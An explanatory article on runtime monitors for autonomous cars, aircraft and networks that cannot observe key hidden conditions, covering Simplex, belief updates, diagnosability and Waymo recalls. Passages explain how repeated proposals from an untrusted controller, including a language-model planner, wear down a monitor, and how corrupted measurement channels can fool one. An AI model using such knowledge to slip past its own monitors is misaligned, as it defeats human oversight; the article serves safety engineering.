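# How a runtime monitor should respond when it cannot observe the condition it faces

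## What a runtime monitor does, and why one reading can hide two conditions

A runtime monitor is a component that checks an autonomous system while it operates and can raise an alarm or trigger a response. Engineers add one when they cannot prove in advance that the main controller is safe, which is usually the case for controllers built on machine learning. Aircraft, robots and self-driving cars use runtime monitors.

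A monitor works from sensor readings, and the readings can leave out the fact that matters most. A camera may show water across a road without showing how deep it is. If the water is shallow, the car can slow down and drive through. If it is deep, the car should stop short of it. The picture is the same in both cases, and the monitor cannot put off the choice, because doing nothing means driving on. (A recall of real robotaxis over flooded roads shows that the case is not far-fetched.)

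### The Simplex architecture

In the standard design, an untrusted controller proposes an action, a monitor checks it, and a trusted fallback takes over if the check fails. The fallback is whatever behaviour the system uses when it can no longer rely on its normal controller.

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, proposed this arrangement, under the name Simplex, because factories were keeping outdated control software to avoid faulty upgrades that could halt production. In Simplex, the new software runs in application units, which communicate with the rest of the system only through a trusted safety unit. For a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran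 and insert any bug they liked. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the control but never degrade it.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but have no such proof for a fast one. They run the fast program, which can rearrange the items but not alter them, and check that the output is in order. If the output is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the answer is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

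Physical controllers are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a given steering command is the right one. Sha's rule therefore tests only whether the machine would still be within its stability margin after the command. The monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows the rest. Similarly, the Boeing 777's normal flight controller should keep the aircraft within limits that a simpler controller, based on the older 747, can handle.

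The check has to come early enough for the fallback to work. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. In the paper's model of a car approaching a wall, the car can stop in time exactly when v² ≤ 2ad, where v is the speed, d is the distance to the wall and a is the strongest braking available (set to 1 in the paper).

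To apply that limit, the monitor needs a value for every term in it. The 1995 report states this requirement as an assumption: "We assume that the plant states are observable and controllable", where the plant is the machine under control. That is reasonable for a pendulum with sensors on it, but less so for a car on a road whose grip is uncertain. At 18 metres per second (40 mph), a car that can brake at 7 m/s² stops in about 23 metres, while one that manages only 3 m/s² needs 54. If the wall is 30 metres away, the car can stop in time on the first surface but not on the second, even though the speed and distance readings are the same. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats Simplex as the special case, within a wider theory, in which the evidence leaves exactly one possible state.

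Many later designs build on Simplex. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed that checks during operation can replace the advance proof that the backup controller is safe. Other designs adjust the proposed action instead of switching controllers. A component that changes or blocks a potentially harmful action is called a safety filter, or a shield when it works on a discrete model.

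The untrusted part has also changed, and may now be a learned policy or a language-model planner that tries again after a rejection. Retrying weakens the check. Wan and colleagues consider a case where every proposal is unsafe and the monitor wrongly passes each one with probability 0.05. If the errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe proposal gets through is 0.40 after ten proposals and 0.92 after fifty.

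### Detecting a problem, identifying its cause, choosing a response

Handling a failure involves three jobs, and each can succeed while another fails. The monitor may detect that something is wrong, it may identify the cause, and it or another component must then choose what to do. People often say that a monitor "catches" a failure without distinguishing these jobs.

Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 rescue that did not depend on identifying why the aircraft was in danger. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up. The system activates when the projected flight path meets the terrain, whether the pilot has fainted or misread an instrument, and both cases call for the same manoeuvre.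 The cause does matter during a landing, when the pilot is flying towards the ground on purpose, and the system's requirements rule out activation then. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

Detecting a problem helps only if it leads to an effective response. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a paper on monitoring for automated driving, compares several monitors in a test where animals cross the road. A rule-based monitor called RSS detected the conflict and requested braking, but the component that ranks plans gave the original plan a higher score, and the car drove on. Later braking did not prevent the collisions. In another test, a monitor based on the driving model's uncertainty produced a warning, but the warning did not last for the three consecutive updates needed to trigger a response, so the car hit a pedestrian. Both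 cases were picked to showcase a competing system, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often.

A prompt response can still be the wrong one. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, consider a delivery drone whose vision system has become unreliable. If the drone lands as a fallback, it may come down in trees or on a road. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, makes the broader claim that no response is safe in every situation, since even an immediate stop can be hazardous for a robot that is balancing or bearing a load.

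Some recent architectures assign the jobs to separate components. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) tests a vehicle system in which one monitor looks for disagreement among several AI perception models, and another looks for objects unlike those in the training data. Both send flags to a separate reaction component, which excludes the inconsistent models when there is disagreement and switches to a simpler perception method without AI when an object is unfamiliar. The last resort is a manoeuvre such as an emergency stop, which should bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which it can remain.

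The second monitor's flag means only that the scene contains something unfamiliar. The system can switch perception methods without identifying the object, but it must identify the cause when two possible causes require different responses and no available response suits both.

### The terms of the problem

A *hidden condition* is a fact about the environment or the system that affects safety but that the monitor cannot observe directly, such as water depth or road grip. An *observation* is the sensor data from one moment. The *history* is the record of observations and the system's actions so far. A *response policy* is the rule that maps this history to a response, which may be to carry on, stop, or take another reading.

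There are two common ways to summarise a history. A *belief* is a probability distribution over the hidden conditions, given the history, such as 0.9 for shallow water and 0.1 for deep. The *belief support* is the set of conditions that the history has not ruled out. In this example it contains both shallow and deep water, whether the probability of deep water is one half or one in a million. A belief contains more information, but somebody has to supply its probabilities, and they may be wrong.

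The usual mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by listing its parts:

- a set of states the world can be in, and a set of actions;
- the probability that an action taken in one state leads to each other state;
- the reward (or cost) of each action in each state;
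- a set of possible observations, and the probability of each one given the last action and the state it led to.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the decision-maker receives observations but not the state. Kaelbling and colleagues split the decision-maker into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which turns the belief into an action. If the model is right, the belief retains everything in the history that is relevant to the present state, so the policy doesn't need to store the full record. The policy does need the whole belief, not just the most probable state. If the belief assigns a probability of 0.9 to shallow water, a decision-maker that acts on the most probable state will drive in, no matter how bad deep water would be.

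Many monitors output only a level of risk. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor as a function from a sequence of observations to a number between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, an autonomous plane approaches a runway with vehicles on it, and the number estimates the probability that the plane will come too close to a vehicle within a set time. The monitor raises an alarm when the estimate passes a threshold. It receives only perceived positions, so even the best possible estimate is an average over the true situations that could have produced them.

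That average can hide information needed to choose a response. A risk of 0.1 could mean a known situation in which one attempt in ten ends badly, or a one-in-ten chance that the plane is in a situation in which every attempt ends badly. The alarm is the same in both cases, but only in the second could another observation reveal which situation the plane is in.

### Why the history helps

The simplest response policy chooses each action from the latest reading alone. Kaelbling and colleagues describe how a robot using such a policy to navigate an office building takes the same action in every corridor that looks the same.

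A robot in a row of four squares shows the value of memory. The robot can recognise the third square, which is the goal, but the other three look identical. It is equally likely to start in any of those three. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way with probability 0.1, and if the robot runs into the end of the row, it stays put. The robot tries to move east twice and does not see the goal after either move.

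| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After one move east, no goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After two moves east, no goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The latest reading is "not the goal" in every row, but the robot has gone from knowing almost nothing to being fairly confident that it is at the eastern end and should turn back. The belief support has not changed, because moves can fail and so all three ordinary squares remain possible.

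There is no upper limit on how much reward an agent can lose by having no memory. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), using an example with two states that look identical and two actions, A and B. In the first state, A earns a reward and leads to the second state, where B earns the same reward and leads back to the first. The wrong action in either state loses the same amount and leaves the state unchanged.

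Suppose the reward is 1 and each step counts for nine-tenths as much as the step before. A controller that could see the state would collect a total of 10. Always choosing the same action yields −8 at best, because after one success the controller is stuck in the wrong state. Tossing a coin at each step averages 0. Alternating between A and B yields at least 8, and it requires only a record of the last action, with no useful sensor reading. Multiplying the reward multiplies the gaps between these totals, so the loss from confusing just two states can be arbitrarily large.

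Memory is especially useful in this example because the actions change the hidden state predictably. A car's actions do not change the depth of a flood. When the hidden condition stays fixed, memory helps only if some past readings were more likely under one condition than another.

### A flooded road in invented numbers

A car is travelling on a 40 mph road when its monitor detects water ahead. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and losses are in arbitrary units.

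| | Water is shallow | Water is deep |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, once the monitor has detected water | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cost of continuing slowly | 0 | 100 |
| Cost of stopping before the water | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of one extra sensor reading | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that the extra reading is "deep" | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Probability that the extra reading is "shallow" | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The hidden condition is the depth of the water. Taking a reading adds a penalty of 1, and the car must still choose whether to continue or stop, then incur the penalty for that action. The reading lets the policy respond differently to different histories, for example by stopping after "deep" and continuing after "shallow", where otherwise the car would have to treat every stretch of detected water alike. Neither result is conclusive, because the sensor misses deep water one time in ten and gives a false "deep" for shallow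 water one time in five. Either reading therefore changes the car's belief about the depth but leaves both depths in the belief support.

The example's biggest simplification is its penalty for stopping, which is small and the same at either depth. On a real 40 mph road, the penalty would depend on the traffic behind the car, and a driver following too closely may also be a hidden condition.

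## Find which hidden conditions matter and whether they can be told apart

An autonomous car fails to observe many things around it, but most of them don't affect what it should do. Designers can find the ones that do by listing hidden conditions against the available responses in a table. The table below covers the flooded road and adds another hidden condition, a driver following too closely to stop in time.

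| Hidden condition | Continue slowly | Stop before the water |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow water, clear road behind | acceptable | acceptable |
| Shallow water, close follower | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Deep water, clear road behind | unacceptable | acceptable |
| Deep water, close follower | unacceptable | unacceptable |

Suppose the car has no view behind it, so all four conditions produce the same readings. The car should continue if the water is shallow and a follower is close, but stop if the water is deep and the road behind is clear, and no response suits both. The car doesn't need to tell two conditions apart if they share an acceptable response. With a clear road behind, for example, it can stop whatever the depth.

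A rear-facing sensor would resolve that conflict without measuring the water. In the bottom row, neither response works, so no sensor would help. The designers must either find another response or keep the car off such roads.

The entries depend on what the designers will accept. In the running example, stopping has a penalty of 5 at either depth. If that is acceptable, the car can stop at all detected water, and the monitor does not need to determine the depth. But nine in ten of those stops would be needless, and an operator might rule that out. If so, shallow and deep water share no acceptable response, and the monitor has to tell them apart.

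Checking pairs is enough when there are only two responses. With three, a group of conditions can conflict even though no pair in it does. Say a car has an object in its lane and can brake hard, swerve left or drive over it. Braking is wrong if someone is close behind, swerving is wrong if another car is in the blind spot, and driving over the object is wrong if it is solid. If exactly one of these dangers is present, then for any two of them there is one response that suits both cases, but no response suits all three.

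### The flooded-road recall

The robotaxi company Waymo recalled 3,791 of its automated driving systems in May 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes an unoccupied car that came to an impassable flood on a 40 mph road on 20 April. The car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed".

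The car detected the water, so a better water detector would not have prevented this. The failure was in the response, because slowing down is acceptable in shallow water but not in deep water. Waymo left the filing's entry for the cause blank, so it is unclear whether the software misjudged the depth or had no rule for stopping.

The same day, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It didn't change how the cars assess water. These restrictions narrowed the operational design domain, the places, times and weather in which a system may operate, so that the cars would avoid floods rather than have to judge their depth.

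The restriction reduces service, and it works only as well as Waymo can predict floods. A restriction based on weather could miss a flood caused by a burst water main on a dry day. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

### Closed lanes and an officer out of sight

Waymo also used operating restrictions to deal with closed freeway lanes, and the problem returned after it lifted them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first set of incidents. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too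 much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. If the second explanation is right, recognising the zone more reliably would not have been enough.

Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating its software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The update improved recognition and changed the priorities. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, so they respond even when they haven't determined whether they are in one.

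The incidents continued after that. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None of the eleven involved a collision or injury. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Its new recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November the only remedy was to stay off freeways.

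Maps can include a planned closure, but police sometimes close a road without notice. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across every lane to hold traffic back. One Waymo car tried to pass the patrol car. To keep a car away from every rolling roadblock, an operator would have to keep it off every road where police use them.

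A second November recall concerned intersections where a person directs the traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then briefly lost sight of the officer because something blocked its view. Waymo completed a software update for this problem on 6 November. With the officer hidden, the intersection can look like an ordinary one. But the car had seen the officer moments earlier, so it could use its history to tell the two cases apart even when it couldn't do so from the latest image. Designers therefore need to compare whole histories when deciding which conditions look alike.

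### When two histories must not look the same

Control theorists answered a yes-or-no version of this question in 1988, in papers by Lin and Wonham and by Cieslak, Desclaux, Fawaz and Varaiya. They studied discrete-event systems, which model a machine as a sequence of separate events, such as "water appears" or "the car drives on". A supervisor observes some events and can block some events. The designer specifies which sequences the supervisor should allow.

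A supervisor can enforce the specification only if the specification satisfies a condition called *observability*. Wan and colleagues summarise this condition as saying that histories the supervisor cannot tell apart must not require conflicting decisions. More exactly, if two allowed histories s and s′ produce the same observations, then any event that the supervisor can block and the specification allows after s must also be allowed after s′, if it could occur there.

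On the flooded road, suppose s ends at shallow water and s′ at deep water, and both produce the same camera images. A specification that allows the car to drive on after s but not after s′ fails the condition. A specification that forbids driving on in both cases meets it, but the car then stops at every flood. Observability therefore depends on both the sensors and the specification.

A related property, *diagnosability*, concerns identifying the hidden condition whether or not the response depends on it. Sampath and colleagues introduced it for discrete-event systems in 1995. *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021) describes it as the requirement that, some fixed number of events after a fault, the observations make it certain that a fault has occurred. That number can be large, and the definition doesn't require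 the diagnosis to arrive before the harm.

Paoli and Lafortune (2005), in *Safe diagnosability for fault-tolerant supervision of discrete-event systems*, added that deadline. Their earlier conference paper, *Safe diagnosability of discrete event systems*, required detection before the system executes a forbidden sequence of events. *Decentralized Diagnosis of Event-Driven Systems for Safely Reacting to Failures* extends the requirement to several monitors with different sensors, where at least one monitor must detect the fault in time. Under this extension, every fault must be detected by some monitor within a bounded delay, and if one more event could make the faulty behavior unsafe, some monitor must detect the fault immediately.

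A diagnosis can come before the harm and still be too late to prevent it. Paoli, Sartini and Lafortune treat safe diagnosability as a necessary step towards fault-tolerant control, in which the supervisor reacts to a detected fault by switching to more modest goals. That reaction also takes time, so *Detection and Mitigation of Classes of Attacks in Supervisory Control Systems* (2018) tests whether the system can reach an unsafe state before the diagnosis, and whether it can reach one afterwards through events that the supervisor cannot block. The second failure occurs if a car detects that the water is deep when it is already skidding towards it.

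### Running two copies of the model

Engineers can check these properties by running two copies of the system model side by side, one with the hidden condition and one without, and searching for a pair of histories that produce identical observations. The structure that records this search is called a *verifier*.

Here is a small invented model of the approach to the flood. The kerb shows through shallow water, but only from close up.

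| Distance to the water | Reading if shallow | Reading if deep | Same reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | water | water | yes |
| 40 m | water | water | yes |
| 20 m | water, kerb visible | water, kerb hidden | no |

The search goes as follows:

1. Start one copy in shallow water and the other in deep water, both at 60 metres.
2. Move both copies forward whenever they can produce the same reading. If the model contains events that no sensor detects, let either copy take such an event alone.
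3. Record every pair of states that the copies reach. Each path through the recorded pairs is a pair of histories that the monitor cannot tell apart.
4. Look for a loop of pairs in which the copy with the hidden condition keeps moving. If there is one, the histories can stay identical for ever.

If the car keeps driving, the copies match at 60 and 40 metres and separate at 20, when the kerb reading arrives, so the monitor can always determine the depth. This makes the depth diagnosable, but not safely diagnosable, because the reading may arrive too late for the car to stop. At 18 m/s, the car needs 23 metres to stop on a good surface and 54 on a slippery one.

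If the car slows to 9 m/s before the 20-metre point, it needs about 6 metres to stop on the good surface and 13.5 on the slippery one, so the same reading now comes in time. Slowing down helps only if the car then stops when it cannot see the kerb.

Suppose the car instead stops at 40 metres and waits. Both copies then produce "water" in an endless loop, so waiting never reveals the depth. The control policy therefore affects what the monitor can learn. For this reason, Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998) argue in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* that engineers should design the controller and the diagnosis together.

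The two-copy method, or *verifier*, is popular because it takes less computation than an older method, the *diagnoser*, which tracks the set of all states that fit the observations. A model with 20 states has about a million such sets, but only 400 ordered pairs of states for the verifier to check. In general, the verifier takes polynomial time, while the diagnoser can take exponential time. The delay before a diagnosis can still be long. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) bounds the number of observations needed by the number of possible sets, which can grow exponentially with the number of states.

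The method also extends to sensors that fail. *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (2022) includes only pairs of histories in which the sensor failures obey a stated rule. Diagnosis is impossible if, at every point in some endless faulty history, the output so far matches that of a normal history. A stricter rule about failures removes some of these matches, but the result depends on whether real sensors follow the rule.

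If a system stops soon after a fault, the further events in the definition of diagnosability never occur, so the fault doesn't count against diagnosability even if nobody could have detected it. Engineers often make a stopped system "continue" by adding an invisible event that repeats forever, but *A remark on diagnosability verification* (2026) shows that this can make a diagnosable model undiagnosable. For a car, the histories that end include crashes, so engineers should decide explicitly how the check treats such histories.

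The verifier checks only which results are possible, not how likely they are, so it is too strict for noisy sensors. In the running example, the extra sensor can give either result at either depth, so the two copies can match forever and the verifier finds that the monitor can never be certain. But the sensor is four and a half times as likely to read "deep" when the water is deep as when it isn't, so a monitor can still use its readings as evidence of the depth.

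### A limit on false permissions and false refusals

How well a monitor can use such evidence depends on how much the probabilities differ. Take an action that is acceptable under condition x and unacceptable under condition x′. Three numbers describe the problem:

- the *false permission rate* α, the probability that the monitor permits the action under x′;
- the *false refusal rate* β, the probability that it refuses the action under x;
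- the *statistical distance* δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two conditions give to any set of possible observations. It is 0 if every observation is exactly as likely under one condition as under the other, and 1 if the observations always reveal which condition holds.

Wan and colleagues proved that α + β + δ ≥ 1 for every monitor.

The bound follows from the definition of δ. The monitor permits the action after some observations and refuses it after others. It permits with probability 1 − β under x and with probability α under x′. By definition, these two probabilities can differ by at most δ, so (1 − β) − α ≤ δ, which rearranges to α + β ≥ 1 − δ. Random choices by the monitor don't help, because a coin toss has the same probabilities under both conditions.

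In the original theorem, the monitor approves a set of actions at once, and α is the probability that the set contains an unsafe action. This probability is at least as large as the probability of permitting one particular unsafe action, so the bound still holds.

For the flooded road, the action is "continue", x is shallow water and x′ is deep water. The sensor reports "shallow" with probability 0.8 in shallow water and 0.1 in deep water, so the distance is 0.7.

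| Rule | False permission | False refusal | Sum with the distance of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 0 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Always continue | 1 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Continue only after "shallow" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| After "shallow", toss a coin; otherwise stop | 0.05 | 0.6 | 1.35 |

Permitting "continue" only after a "shallow" reading meets the bound exactly, because 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 1. No other rule that uses this one reading can have a smaller total of false permissions and false refusals. The coin toss halves the false permissions but triples the false refusals.

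The bound does not depend on the probability that the water is deep. Deep water is no easier to recognise when it is rare. The probability matters when designers weigh the two kinds of error, because a false permission is far more harmful than a false refusal.

Engineers can also use the bound to specify a sensor. To permit "continue" in deep water at most one time in a thousand and refuse it in shallow water at most one time in twenty, they need a distance of at least 0.949. The extra sensor falls well short of that. If its errors are independent, two readings raise the distance to 0.77 and three raise it to about 0.87. If a reflection on the water causes the same error in every reading, the second and third readings add nothing.

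Wan and colleagues give a formula for how quickly repeated readings can help when the noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve) and the readings depend linearly on the hidden condition. If changing from one condition to the other shifts each reading by at most d standard deviations, the distance after T readings is at most d√T/2. When d is 0.1, the distance is at most 0.25 after 25 readings and 0.5 after 100. If the shift is zero for every test the monitor could make, the distance stays at zero after any number of readings.

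When the distance is zero, α + β must be at least 1. A monitor that wrongly permits the action one time in a hundred must then wrongly refuse it at least 99 times in a hundred. Wan and colleagues describe this case as the statistical form of the 1988 observability condition and claim no credit for the qualitative idea. They add a lower limit on the combined error rate for conditions that the monitor can partly distinguish.

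The bound leaves several ways to operate safely. Designers can keep the ambiguous conditions from arising, as Waymo tried to do with its weather controls. The monitor can choose from the common safe set, the actions that are safe under every condition it has not ruled out. It can also hand over to a fallback that engineers have shown to be safe under both conditions. Always stopping is compatible with the bound too, but the monitor would then refuse to continue through any shallow flood. Where designers permit a small risk, the monitor can sometimes allow an action that is not certain to be safe. The bound excludes a monitor that reliably permits an action under one condition and reliably refuses it under the other when the observations barely differ.

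### When an attacker controls some of the readings

An attacker may be able to make two conditions produce the same readings when they would normally produce different ones. The statistical distance in the bound is then zero. A false-alarm rate measured in ordinary use gives little guidance in this case, because the attacker chooses which errors the monitor makes.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) uses a model of a mobile phone network to work out what a monitor needs when it cannot observe the condition it faces. A learned controller shifts traffic between cells, the areas that base stations serve. A monitor hands control to a fallback when the load on the cells gets too far from its target. Many of the monitor's readings come from reports sent by phones, and some of those phones may belong to an attacker.

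An attacker could use phones to create real congestion and report it truthfully, but the monitor would then see the true load and could respond. Al-Eryani's theorems concern an attacker who can set up to q of the monitor's measurement channels to any values. The analysis doesn't cover an attacker who can alter the base stations.

If two depth gauges read 10 cm and 60 cm and one may be corrupt, nobody can tell which is right. With a third gauge, the two uncorrupted ones agree, so the monitor can use their reading. In general, a monitor with q corrupt gauges needs at least q + 1 uncorrupted ones, or 2q + 1 altogether.

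Network channels are harder to compare, because each measures something different. The corresponding condition, *2q-sparse observability*, is that after any 2q channels are removed, enough successive readings from the rest still determine the network's state. To see why the number doubles, suppose a safe load pattern and a dangerous one differ on only 2q channels. The network is in the dangerous pattern, and the attacker changes q of those channels to match the safe one. The monitor cannot tell whether the network is dangerous and those q channels are corrupt, or the network is safe and the other q are corrupt.

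Al-Eryani proves that, with no measurement noise or reaction delay, this condition is necessary and sufficient for one kind of monitor to guarantee safety, the kind that leaves the learned controller alone until the load crosses a trigger level. The proof of necessity also assumes that the attacker, who can influence the controller, can drive the network into the hidden dangerous pattern. That assumption failed in 5 of the 14 configurations tested, where the network had too few controls to reach the pattern.

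In one simulation, six cells form a ring and the monitor has eight channels. The system can tolerate one corrupted channel, but the attacker controls two. A load deviation of 1 counts as an overload.

| Monitor | Largest load deviation | Fallback takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the possible state that the attacker prefers | 52.9 | never |
| Uses an ordinary least-squares estimate | 0.770 | step 14 |
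| Refuses to choose between possible states (fail-closed) | 0.228 | step 5 |
| Falls back when any possible state crosses the trigger level | 0.580 | step 13 |
| Same rule, but with an out-of-date estimate | 18.5 | step 18 |

The fourth monitor keeps the whole set of states that fit the readings. As long as the true state is in the set, this monitor cannot miss a danger, and it lets the learned controller run longer than the fail-closed monitor does. But the attacker can still force a switch to the fallback by driving the load up to the trigger level. The network then stays safe but loses the use of its learned controller. The monitor works out the state from several past readings, and it reacts too late if it doesn't project that state forward to the present, as the last row shows. The least-squares monitor also stayed safe, but only in this one attack, and it has no guarantee.

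The monitor can tolerate more corrupted channels when it has less to determine. It only needs to determine which side of the safety limit the network is on, so it doesn't have to distinguish between states on the same side. On the six-cell ring, the number of corrupted channels it can tolerate rises from one to two if safety depends on only one cell, and to three if safety depends only on the total load. The number stays at one if safety depends on three neighbouring cells. Across 32 network layouts, defining safety by total load raised the number in 78% of cases, but never where the cells formed a one-way chain.

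Trusted measurements, such as the counters inside a base station, help even more. Phones can influence these counters by sending real traffic, but they cannot forge the counts. The network still tolerates only one corrupted channel with two such counters on the ring, but three counters alone determine the state, so all six phone-based channels can be corrupt at once. The counters' positions also matter. In one comparison, two neighbouring counters gave better protection than two far apart, and Al-Eryani recommends calculating the best positions for each network.

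Noise weakens these results. If the noise has a known limit, the monitor that keeps the whole set of possible states remains safe, but it may hand over control unnecessarily. It avoids unnecessary handovers exactly when γ ≥ 2v/(τ − τ₀), where v is the limit on the noise, τ is the level that triggers the fallback, and τ₀ is the level up to which the learned controller should be free to run. The margin γ measures how clearly the least visible safety-relevant difference shows in the readings after the worst 2q channels are removed. In Al-Eryani's example, γ is 0.913, τ is 0.30 and τ₀ is 0.20, so the monitor avoids unnecessary handovers if the noise limit is at most about 0.046. If the noise has no firm limit, the true state may fall outside the set, and the safety guarantee holds only with some probability.

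The attack requires a good model of the network. When the attacker's model was off by 1%, the false readings revealed the attack in 92% of trials, and at 0.5% they did so in 76%. These figures come from simulations of a simplified linear network, so they are weak evidence of detection rates in a real one.

The argument about trusted measurements also applies outside phone networks. Al-Eryani points out that if a monitor judges software agents only by their messages and by models of those agents, it has no input outside the attacker's reach. Such a monitor cannot tolerate even one corrupted channel, however accurate it is on honest mistakes.

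## Keep track of which conditions are still possible

While the system operates, the monitor has to use each reading and the designers' list of hidden conditions to update either its belief support or its belief. Both kinds of update require the designers to specify what can happen, and updating a belief also requires them to specify how often it happens.

### Updating the belief support

Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, describe both updates. The belief support works like this:

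1. Start with every state in which the system could begin and which could produce the first reading.
2. As time moves on, replace each state in the set with all the states that could follow it.
3. When a new reading arrives, remove every state that could not have produced it, then return to step 2.

The flood's depth stays fixed during the approach, so only the third step matters on the flooded road. In the model with the kerb, both depths stay in the set at 60 and 40 metres, and a visible kerb at 20 metres removes deep water from the set. The noisy extra sensor never removes anything, so the set still contains deep water even after a hundred "shallow" readings in a row.

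A monitor that uses the belief support reports the risk of the most dangerous state in the set. With the noisy sensor, it therefore gives the same answer whatever the reading, so taking a reading leaves the car worse off. But wrong probabilities cannot affect the monitor's answer, because it doesn't use any.

Junges and colleagues give the example of a plane that is about to land while a maintenance vehicle crosses near the runway. The plane's sensor places the vehicle on the right, then in the middle, then on the left. Four states fit these readings. In one, the vehicle is still in the middle as the plane arrives, so the monitor has to report a high risk. If the monitor also has probabilities, and the vehicle is known to keep moving, that state has a probability of only about 0.0001.

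### Updating the belief

The belief update follows the same steps with numbers attached. The monitor spreads the probability of each state over the states that could follow it, multiplies each result by the probability of the new reading in that state, and divides by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1. Here is the calculation for a "deep" reading on the flooded road:

| | Shallow | Deep |
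|---|---|---|
| Belief before the reading | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of a "deep" reading | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Product of the two | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Belief after dividing by the total, 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The water is still more likely to be shallow, because shallow floods are nine times as common and one in five of them gives a false "deep" reading. After a "shallow" reading, the products are 0.72 for shallow water and 0.01 for deep, and the probability of deep water falls to 0.014. A monitor that raises an alarm when this probability exceeds 0.05 would now do so after "deep" but not after "shallow". A safety filter that acts on the belief can also limit the probability of harm from each action.

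If the sensor's errors are independent, the monitor can update the probability of deep water after every reading. Each "deep" reading multiplies the odds of deep water by 4.5, and each "shallow" reading divides them by 8. Two "deep" readings raise the probability of deep water to 0.69, while two "shallow" readings would lower it to 0.0017.

The same update can account for faults in the system itself. Wilcox (2010), in *Runtime verification for stochastic systems*, wanted to monitor systems such as semi-autonomous cars, but the available tools assumed that the system's state was known and its hardware worked. Wilcox's monitor maintains a probability distribution over hidden states, including hardware failures.

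A monitor can sometimes follow a simple rule instead of calculating the belief while the system runs. Van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, consider a car that may be on a dry road, on ice or off the road, with a sensor that reads "icy" both on ice and off the road. In their model, the probability that the car has left the road is 0.1 after one "icy" reading that follows a dry one, and a second "icy" reading raises it to 0.59. If the threshold is 0.25 and the monitor only has to handle three readings, it can raise an alarm after two "icy" readings in a row.

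The method finds such rules automatically and checks them against the model. It has produced monitors that are provably correct on 10²² sequences of readings, although the check is computationally hard in general. The proof assumes the model's probabilities are correct.

### When some choices have no probabilities

Often some of the probabilities are unknown. Suppose deep water has a probability of 0.1 if an upstream floodgate is open and 0.02 if it is shut, and nobody knows how likely the operator is to open it. The monitor then needs two beliefs, one for each gate position. After a "deep" reading, the probability of deep water is 0.33 if the gate is open and 0.08 if it is shut.

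Junges and colleagues have the monitor report the higher figure. They define the risk after a sequence of readings as the highest average risk over all the ways the unknown choices could have gone.

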